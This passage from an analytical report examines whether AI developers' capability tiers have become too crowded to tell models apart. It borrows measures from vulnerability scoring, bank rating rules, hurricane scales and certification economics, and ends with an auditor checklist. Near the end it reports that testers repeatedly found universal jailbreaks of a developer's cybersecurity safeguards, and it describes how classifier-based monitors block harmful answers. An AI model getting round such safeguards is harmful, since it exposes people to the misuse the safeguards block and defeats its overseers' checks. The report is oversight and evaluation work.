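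A rule that selects more flaws will usually catch more of the exploited ones, so a fair comparison has to hold the number selected constant. Jacobs and colleagues let each rule select about 15% of all flaws, or roughly 28,000, using the scores of 1 December 2022. They then checked which flaws attackers tried to exploit over the next 30 days. The table includes this comparison and others that hold coverage roughly constant instead.

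| Rule | Date | Flaws selected | PPV | Coverage | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 9.1 or above | December 2022 | About 15% | 6.1% | 33.5% | 2.2 |
| EPSS version 2, equal effort | December 2022 | About 15% | 18.5% | 69.9% | 4.7 |
| EPSS version 3, equal effort | December 2022 | About 15% | 24.1% | 90.4% | 6.0 |
| CVSS 7 or above | December 2022 | 58.1% | – | 82.1% | 1.4 |
| EPSS version 3, equal coverage | December 2022 | 7.3% | – | 82% | 11.2 |
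| CVSS 7 or above | Early 2025 | 50.7% | 6% | 74.6% | 1.5 |
| EPSS version 4, equal coverage | Early 2025 | 6% | 47% | About 75% | 12.4 |

When EPSS version 3 and CVSS each selected the same number of flaws to fix, EPSS selected 2.7 times as many of the exploited ones. Its PPV, the share of selected flaws that were exploited, was four times as high. The two ratios should be equal if both systems selected from the same list, but the CVSS row implies that attackers exploited about 2.7% of all flaws that month, and the EPSS row implies 4%. Coverage, the share of exploited flaws that each system selected, is the safer comparison.

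A high PPV can also come with very low coverage. The US government keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which made up 0.5% of all flaws. Fixing only those would have given a PPV of 53.2% but covered just 5.9% of the flaws that attackers tried to use that month. An AI tier reserved for models with proven abilities could also have low coverage.

Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* introduced version 5, the newest, in June 2026. The company scores each version by how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest. A perfect model would score 1 and random guessing about 0.025. On the same data, version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514. The announcement doesn't state this gain in terms of effort or coverage, so the comparison at equal effort still uses version 3.

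Nearly all these figures come from people who build EPSS. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that FIRST publishes its general methods and results but not the underlying data, model or code, so outsiders would find the results hard to reproduce. A separate study, *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025), tested EPSS combined with CVSS and the government list on 28,377 flaws. The combination cut the number needing urgent work from about 16,000 to about 850 and still covered more than 85% of actual threats. That result supports using EPSS alongside other inputs, including CVSS.

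The record of outcomes is incomplete, too. Jacobs and colleagues counted any detected attempt, whether or not it succeeded. Their sensors detect only attacks they have been programmed to recognise, and they detect network attacks better than other kinds. They also can't distinguish a criminal from a researcher testing a flaw. If attackers exploited some of the flaws counted as unexploited, the true PPV of both rules is higher than the table shows.

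An auditor of AI tiers can use the equal-effort comparison to compare the models in a tier with the same number of models chosen by a finer measure. When most models are in one tier, however, the two lists will overlap heavily. OpenAI has placed 16 of 21 models in High for biology, and any other list of 16 from those 21 must share at least 11 models with it. The comparison becomes informative only for a shorter list, such as the four models that most need an uplift trial. Security teams can shorten their list by raising the cut-off from 7 to 9.1, because each CVSS label is based on a numerical score. An auditor who has only the label High would have to pick the four models at random.

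The comparison goes no further, because EPSS is trained on attempted attacks. Sensors record attempts to exploit about 12,000 different flaws every month, and EPSS's developers use these records to train the model and measure how well it works. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes.

### Basel's rule against crowded grades

Banks grade borrowers by how likely they are to default on their loans. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank can use its own estimates of that risk to calculate the capital it must hold. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *IRB approach*, part of the international standards for banks, requires these banks to have a meaningful distribution of borrowers across grades, with "no excessive concentrations".

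For loans to companies, governments and other banks, a bank normally needs at least seven grades for borrowers that haven't defaulted and one for those that have. Risk must increase from each grade to the next one down. A grade with a plus or minus, such as B+, counts toward the seven only if the bank has written separate criteria for it and estimated a separate probability of default.

The rule doesn't give a number for "excessive", but the Herfindahl index could provide one. The index is 0.14 when borrowers are spread evenly across seven grades and 1 when they are all in one grade.

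A bank may keep a crowded grade if it has convincing evidence that the grade covers a reasonably narrow band of default probabilities and that every borrower in the grade falls within that band. If the bank lends mainly to one kind of borrower, it must have enough grades within those borrowers' range of risk to avoid undue crowding. Dividing the crowded range more finely is therefore better than evening out the distribution by moving borrowers into grades where they don't belong.

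Basel's standard is more useful for AI tiers than a fixed limit on the share of models in one tier. Under it, Anthropic would need evidence that its 16 models at ASL-3 or CB-1 all pose similar biological risks. Their scores on Epoch's index vary widely, which would make that claim harder to defend, although the index measures only general ability.

The Basel rules also require a bank to grade borrowers more conservatively when it has less information, much as AI developers make precautionary designations. The bank must still have a meaningful distribution of borrowers across grades, so it can't use caution to excuse a crowded grade. AI developers have no equivalent obligation to distribute models across tiers.

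Finer tiers need enough cases to fill them. For retail loans, such as mortgages, the Basel rules require each pool of similar loans to be large enough for the bank to measure losses in the pool and check its estimates. A bank with 100,000 mortgages can create many such pools. Spreading Anthropic's 16 models evenly over seven tiers would leave two or three in each, far too few to estimate how often a model in that tier is hazardous.

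### The accuracy ratio

A bank could spread its borrowers across seven grades and still find defaults equally common in all of them. Supervisors therefore also examine discriminatory power, which is how well the grades separate borrowers that default from those that don't. The European Central Bank's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019), written for the banks it supervises, include an annex of statistics on this for models that predict default.

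A widely used measure is the accuracy ratio, which comes from a curve:

1. Line up the borrowers from the worst grade to the best.
2. Move along the line and plot the share of all borrowers passed so far on the horizontal axis, with the share of all defaulters found so far on the vertical axis.
3. Measure the area between this curve and the diagonal, which is where the curve would lie on average if the bank had assigned grades at random.
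4. Divide this by the same area for a perfect scale, in which every defaulter comes before every other borrower.

The result is 1 for a perfect scale and 0 for a useless one. It is negative if the better grades contain more than their share of defaulters. Suppose a bank has 100 borrowers, 10 of whom default within a year.

| Grade | Borrowers | Defaults | Borrowers so far | Defaulters found so far |
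|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20 | 6 | 20% | 60% |
| Middle | 50 | 3 | 70% | 90% |
| Strong | 30 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The areas under the three stretches of the curve are 0.060, 0.375 and 0.285, which total 0.72. Subtracting the 0.50 under the diagonal leaves 0.22. A perfect scale would place all the defaulters in the first 10% of borrowers and have an area of 0.95, which is 0.45 more than the area under the diagonal. The accuracy ratio is 0.22 / 0.45 = 0.49.

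If the bank merges its weak and middle grades, 70 borrowers, including nine of the ten defaulters, share one grade. The accuracy ratio falls to 0.22, although no borrower has changed. If all 100 borrowers share one grade, the ratio is zero.

The accuracy ratio can also be calculated by pairing each of the 10 defaulters with each of the 90 other borrowers, which gives 900 pairs. In the original grades, the defaulter has the worse grade in 543 pairs and the better grade in 103, and the other 254 are tied. The accuracy ratio is (543 − 103) / 900, or 0.49, as before. Gamma leaves out ties and would fall only from 0.68 to 0.62 after the merger, so the accuracy ratio is the better measure of how much separation between borrowers is lost when a grade is crowded.

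The accuracy ratio depends only on the order of the grades, though. If a bank halved all its estimates of default probability, its accuracy ratio would stay the same, but it would hold far too little capital. Similarly, an AI tier system could rank models perfectly and still have its threshold in the wrong place.

The accuracy ratio can also look impressive when the outcome is rare. Treating each rule from early 2025 as a two-tier scale gives an accuracy ratio of about 0.25 for fixing flaws with a CVSS score of 7 or above, and about 0.71 for EPSS version 4. Yet more than half of the flaws that EPSS selected had no detected attack in the next 30 days. For this reason, Jacobs and colleagues plotted PPV against coverage instead of using a curve closely related to the accuracy ratio.

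An auditor can't calculate the accuracy ratio for AI tiers as a supervisor can for a bank's grades. The ratio comes from a curve that can't be drawn without defaults. Banks record every default, and a large lender sees many each year, but AI tiers have no equivalent record. A positive result in an uplift trial could stand in for a default, but only if every model, designated or not, had its own trial. Some bank portfolios have a milder version of this problem because governments and large banks seldom default. When data are limited, the Basel rules require a conservative bias, which protects the bank but can't show whether its grades are in the right order.

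### Category 5 and the case for a Category 6

The Saffir-Simpson scale sorts hurricanes into five categories by wind speed. Category 5 starts at 70 metres per second (157 miles per hour) and has no upper limit. When the US National Hurricane Center introduced the scale in the early 1970s, the scale also covered storm surge and air pressure. Observers then thought the combined effects of a Category 5 storm would completely destroy any structure, so a sixth category seemed unnecessary. That reasoning applies less well since 2010, when the scale was limited to wind.

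In *The growing inadequacy of an open-ended Saffir-Simpson hurricane wind scale*, Wehner and Kossin (2024) extrapolated the existing scale, capping Category 5 at 86 metres per second (192 miles per hour) and assigning stronger storms to a hypothetical Category 6. Of the 197 storms that reached Category 5 worldwide between 1980 and 2021, five exceeded the new limit, all in the last nine years of the record. One was Haiyan, the deadliest storm in the Philippines since the 19th century.

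A sixth category would hardly reduce the crowding. With five storms in Category 6 and 192 left in Category 5, the tie share among these storms would fall only from 100% to 95%. Supporters want one because the destructive potential of wind rises steeply with its speed and a warming climate makes the strongest storms more likely. Kossin says in Eos' *We've Already Seen Category 6 Hurricanes* that Category 5 therefore "underestimates actual risk".

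The trend depends on consistent measurement. The recent cluster has no precedent once researchers correct the western Pacific records from 1955 to 1966, when the methods used there overestimated wind speeds. In the uncorrected records, eight storms passed 86 metres per second in that period, which would make the recent cluster look less unusual. Changes in AI developers' tests make it similarly difficult to compare models from different years.

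Other experts doubt that a new category would help. The Associated Press (2024) reported the argument that Category 5 already covers "catastrophic damage" from wind, so it is unclear why another category is needed even if storms get stronger. If so, a Category 6 warning would presumably carry the same advice as a Category 5 one. Craig Fugate, a former head of the US emergency management agency, also saw no need for a new category. Kristen Corbosiero, an atmospheric scientist, agreed but said she might change her mind if a rapidly strengthening storm in the Gulf reached that level.

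Wehner and Kossin don't propose changing the scale either. They wanted to raise awareness of the growing risk from wind, and they call for detailed research on how people respond to warnings before anyone changes them. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *You're gonna need a bigger number* reports that wind caused fewer than 15% of the 455 direct hurricane deaths in the United States from 2013 to 2023, excluding Hurricane Maria. Splitting the top wind category would not help people at risk from flooding, just as adding tiers to a biology scale would add no information about cyberattacks.

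OpenAI's Critical tier in cybersecurity, like Category 5 for hurricanes, has no upper limit, so a model far more capable than the four already there would get the same designation. This is a bigger problem for readers than it is in weather forecasting, because a forecaster can always report the wind speed along with the category. OpenAI has no equivalent figure to publish, because its main test for this tier has no numerical threshold.

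An auditor could still borrow Wehner and Kossin's method by drawing a hypothetical line above the top tier on a test that isn't saturated, applying it to every past model, and counting how many cross it and when. The counts would show whether models in the top tier are becoming more varied, but not how much more harm the strongest could do. An auditor has no past catastrophe from which to judge a model well beyond Critical, unlike meteorologists, who can study the destruction Haiyan caused.

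## Deciding whether a crowded tier is a problem

A tier system needs only as many tiers as the developer has different actions to take. If it would apply the same protections to every model in a group, splitting the group into more tiers wouldn't change what the developer does.

Each of the three tiers in OpenAI's framework calls for a different action. Models below High need no safeguards, High models need them before release, and Critical models need them during development as well. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* links these actions to kinds of danger: High models could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical models could open new ones.

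*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts in Oxford, also defines tiers by the safeguards attached to them. But it gives tiers a second purpose, showing the public how much risk it is accepting. A system with one tier per action can fail at this, because models that need the same action may still pose different risks.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, the author regrets the loss of OpenAI's low and medium tiers for a similar reason. The author concedes that these tiers could be called non-functional, since every decent model was at least medium by 2025, but had still found them useful for thinking about capabilities on a scale from 0.0 (no danger) to 4.0 (critical). Published test scores could serve this purpose better than extra tiers, but only if the developer runs comparable tests on each model.

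### When precaution is worth the cost

A precautionary designation puts safeguards on some models that don't need them. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely a model is to be hazardous and how much harm would result from unneeded safeguards or from missing ones.

Let p be the probability that a model is hazardous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Designating the model has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and leaving it undesignated has an expected cost of pM. Designation is therefore cheaper when:

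p > F / (F + M)

Elkan derived this threshold in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) for choosing between two classes when one kind of error does more harm than the other. This version assumes that correct decisions do no harm.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Designate if the probability of hazard is above |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 3.5 times as much | 22% |
| 20 times as much | 4.8% |
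| 100 times as much | 1.0% |

In the earlier example of a rare hazard and a broad designation, the developer designated 18 models, of which only four were hazardous, a PPV of 22%. If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a miss does 20, the 14 false alarms did 14 units of harm, whereas designating no models would have meant four misses and 80 units. If the developer couldn't tell the models apart, it was right to designate them all.

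The figure of 20 is only an illustration. A miss may not lead to a catastrophe, because it's possible that nobody will misuse the unprotected model. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI counts harm as severe if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Suppose that leaving a hazardous model unprotected adds a 2% chance of a $1 billion loss, and that needless safeguards cost $1 million. A miss then costs $20 million on average, which is 20 times the cost of a false alarm. For a widely used model, needless safeguards could cost far more than $1 million.

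The harm from a false alarm also changes over time, and precaution is easier to justify when safeguards interfere less with harmless users. On a test of harmless requests about advanced biology, GPT-5.4 avoided needless refusals 70% of the time, GPT-5.5 92% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99%. These figures exclude blocks by separate monitors. In cybersecurity, OpenAI reports that Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models, but acknowledges that they can interfere with harmless users.

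The cost rule applies to each model, whereas a PPV is an average. If the developer in the example had a test that cleared ten of the 14 harmless models, it could leave those ten undesignated and cut false alarms from 14 to 4. A low PPV can therefore be acceptable until a better test is available.

The rule helps less when a developer treats a model as having crossed the lower threshold if in doubt, but requires proof that it has crossed the upper one. Caputo and colleagues instead recommend a safety buffer that puts borderline models in the higher tier, with larger buffers at higher tiers because the potential harm is greater.

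A developer might reply that a false alarm is also worse at Critical, because the developer has to stop development. Suppose a false alarm is 50 times as bad at Critical as at High, and a miss is ten times as bad. The break-even probability then rises from about 5% to 20%. The developer could be less cautious at Critical than at High, but it still shouldn't wait to act until the model is more likely than not to have the ability.

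The rule also justifies the safeguards but not the loss of information, because a developer could apply High safeguards to all 18 models and still publish which ones it believes have the ability and which ones it can't rule out.

### Why coarse grades can tell buyers more

Coarse grades can give the public more information than exact ones. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) studied certifiers that measure quality precisely but publish only a pass. They argue that a mediocre seller may refuse to be graded if its exact score will be public, but may apply if a pass groups it with better sellers.

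In their simplest example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and buyers judge a seller by its expected quality. If applying for a certificate costs a seller 0.4 and the certifier publishes exact scores, a seller of quality x gets x − 0.4 by applying. It gets x/2, the average quality of all sellers below it, by staying out. The two are equal at x = 0.8, so only the top fifth apply.

With a pass mark of 0.5, sellers that pass average 0.75 in quality and the rest average 0.25. The gain from passing is 0.5, more than the cost of applying, so the whole top half applies. The table shows the mean squared error in buyers' estimates of quality, calculated with Harbaugh and Rasmusen's formulas. A lower error means buyers are better informed.

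| What the certifier publishes | Sellers that apply | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0.083 |
| Exact scores | Top 20% | 0.043 |
| A pass at 0.5 or above | Top 50% | 0.021 |
| A pass from 0.4 to 0.8, and exact scores above that | Top 60% | 0.011 |

If applying costs only 0.1, exact scores give a much smaller error than pass-fail grades (0.0007 compared with 0.021). The mixed scheme can still beat exact scores at that cost if its pass mark and upper cut-off are lowered to match.

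The theory predicts that mandatory labels will be finer than voluntary ones, because nobody has to be persuaded to take part. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found this pattern among environmental labels in developed countries. Only 5 of 174 voluntary labels gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all the mandatory labels gave fine or exact grades, though there were only five of them.

The argument supports AI tiers only weakly. Harbaugh and Rasmusen assume a separate certifier that wants to inform the public, whereas AI developers assign their own models to tiers. Large developers also have less choice about taking part than they once did, since California and the European Union now require them to document how they manage severe risks. OpenAI publishes detailed test scores alongside its tiers, including scores from outside evaluators, so coarse tiers don't seem to be the reason it discloses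 results.

The argument applies better to outside evaluators. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to test a model might get access to more models by promising to publish only whether each one passed.

Coarse grades can also benefit whoever does the grading. *Can Information Imprecision Be Valuable?*, by Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor, explains coarse credit ratings as a result of rating agencies maximising their revenue. In their model, such ratings may still maximise the net benefit to society. So even if a developer prefers coarse tiers for selfish reasons, the tiers aren't necessarily bad.

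### When crowding costs something

Suppose 17 models are in one tier and five of them need a stronger safeguard. Applying the safeguard causes a loss of 1 unit per model, and omitting it from a model that needs it causes a loss of 10. The total loss is 17 units if the developer protects all 17 models and 50 if it protects none. A developer that could identify the five would protect only those and lose 5 units, so being unable to tell the models apart adds at least 12 units to the loss.

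The loss depends on how many of the models need the safeguard.

| Models that need it | Protect none | Protect all | Protect only those that need it | Saved by telling them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 17 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 50 | 17 | 5 | 12 |
| 12 | 120 | 17 | 12 | 5 |
| 17 | 170 | 17 | 17 | 0 |

The last column compares selective protection with the cheaper of the two uniform policies. If all 17 models need the safeguard, or none do, telling them apart saves nothing, even if their test scores are very different. Models in the same tier can therefore differ greatly in capability without anyone choosing the wrong safeguard.

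Better information also has to save more than it costs. If five of the 17 models need the safeguard, the developer should spend at most 12 units on a perfect test of all 17, or about 0.7 units per model. Above that, protecting every model is cheaper.

An imperfect test may save almost nothing. Suppose it finds four of the five models that need the safeguard and wrongly flags two others. The developer uses 6 units to protect six models and loses 10 on the one it missed. The total is 16, only 1 unit less than protecting all 17. A test that finds all five but wrongly flags four others reduces the total to 9. When misses cause large losses, a test used to split a crowded tier must rarely miss a model that needs protection, even if it raises more false alarms.

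### Different safeguards within one tier

Developers already treat models in the same tier differently. Although Sol, Terra and Luna have the same designations, OpenAI gave only Sol and Terra its new activation classifiers, which monitor patterns in a model's internal activity while it writes an answer. If the patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer and runs a separate check to determine whether to block it.

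All three models have a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a second model reads the flagged ones and blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI doesn't explain why Luna lacks the extra classifiers, but it says it has to train and tune them separately for each model, which makes them more expensive than a safeguard it can reuse.

Models that share a tier sometimes have the same safeguards too. OpenAI applied the same safeguards to the August versions of Sol and Luna as to the July ones, so a shared tier for the two versions would not have misled anyone about how OpenAI protected them.

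Anthropic's differences are larger. The six Claude products it released between July and October 2026 are all at CB-1, but they have three different sets of safeguards. Two have the broader biology safeguards, three have the narrower ones, and Mythos 5.1 has safeguards designed to support approved customers' work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

All six products are in the same tier, so they have a tie share of 100% and one effective tier. Grouping them by safeguards instead lowers the tie share to 27% and raises the number of effective tiers to 2.75, so Anthropic evidently makes distinctions between these products that its tiers don't show.

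Finer capability tiers could show only some of these distinctions. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, so no measure of capability could separate them. Their safeguards differ because they serve different customers, and this information belongs in a separate column from the tier.

Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 provide a better reason to add a tier. Anthropic gave Sonnet 5.5 the narrower safeguards after estimating that it was well below Opus 5.5 in its ability to help develop novel weapons. In effect, Anthropic uses an unnamed level between CB-1 and CB-2. A general measure of capability would barely show this difference, because the two models score 167.9 and 169.1 on Anthropic's own capability index.

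Whether this weakens the defence of coarse tiers depends on which decisions the tiers are meant for. Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to match safeguards to tiers. A regulator could require fixed safeguards for each tier, so that the tier determines the action. Or a developer could have a risk budget and choose any safeguards that reduce the risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to combine the two, requiring minimum safeguards for each tier and choosing further ones for each model. Their tiers are detailed enough for setting the minimum but not for choosing the further safeguards.

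### What outsiders miss

A customer who knows only that two Claude models are at CB-1 can't tell which is more likely to block legitimate biology research. OpenAI's designations have a similar limitation, because a model's High designation stays the same for everyone even when approved security researchers and life-science organisations can get fuller access to it.

The label also leaves out how well the safeguards work, which matters more to a regulator. On difficult test sets, OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. The test sets differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but someone who saw only a High rating in both domains would have no reason to expect a gap.

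AISI found a more serious weakness in the cybersecurity safeguards. In every round of testing before launch, often within hours, it found universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get around the safeguards for many prohibited requests. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

Adding capability tiers wouldn't have revealed this weakness, but it would help show how quickly models are approaching the next threshold.

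Most of these details are public, so outsiders miss less if they read the system cards. The crowded tier does the most harm when people rely on the label alone, for example in news reports, contracts or comparisons of many models. Careful readers mainly lose time finding the details and checking that they are comparable.

### The EU rule on an unreached tier

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, requires developers that sign the code to define measurable capability tiers for the systemic risks they identify. These must include "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached by the model". A developer may use other criteria only if tiers don't suit the risk and it isn't one of the risks the code specifies, such as cyber offence.

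This rule ensures that a developer has already described a level of danger worse than its current model presents. The developer must also outline the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. These requirements address a weakness, since Anthropic once left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined.

An empty top tier doesn't separate the models below it. Anthropic's 2026 models are all in the same tier, so their tie share is 100%, even though the tier above them, CB-2, is empty. Adding an empty CB-3 wouldn't change that.

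OpenAI's cybersecurity ladder separates models better than the other ladders counted here, but its top tier is no longer empty. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarises how OpenAI meets the EU code, Tier 3 is the highest cybersecurity tier and has nearly the same definition as Critical. GPT-6 Astra is Critical, so it appears to have reached Tier 3 too, leaving no tier above it. Unless OpenAI has defined another tier in the full version of its framework or in a later revision, its ladder no longer seems to meet the wording of the code.

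Other parts of the code restore more of the missing detail. Before releasing a model, a developer must send the EU's AI Office a report that describes the model's versions and how their risks and safeguards differ. The report must also include all relevant test results and any comparisons with human performance. The AI Office can therefore look for differences between models in a crowded tier, but customers and outside researchers have no automatic right to the full report.

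### A checklist for auditors

1. **Define the count.** Choose one domain, one period and one group of models. Count each distinct model once and include precautionary designations.
2. **Measure the crowding.** Publish the number of models in each tier and the tie share. Check that the result doesn't depend on one model or one debatable way of counting.
3. **Compare the tied models.** Use a relevant test that isn't saturated, and look for differences larger than its margin of error.
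4. **Compare the actions.** List the safeguards on each tied model. Ask whether any differ because of capability, or should.
5. **Weigh the cost.** Estimate what a finer distinction would save and what it would cost to make. Check whether readers can already get the information elsewhere.
6. **Find the cause.** Establish whether the models passed the threshold, the developer couldn't rule it out, or the tests stopped being informative. The cause helps determine the remedy.

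No study supports a particular cut-off for the tie share. A reasonable working rule is to call a tier crowded when the tie share is 90% or more, which means the labels separate at most one pair of models in ten.

| Nearly all pairs tied? | Tied models differ in the relevant ability? | The differences call for different decisions? | Justified conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any answer | Any answer | The ladder still separates models, though it may place some of them wrongly |
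| Yes | Not shown | Unknown | The tier is crowded, but the models may really be alike |
| Yes | Yes | No | The ladder no longer discriminates among these models, but this does no practical harm |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The ladder no longer discriminates among these models, and its users need finer information |
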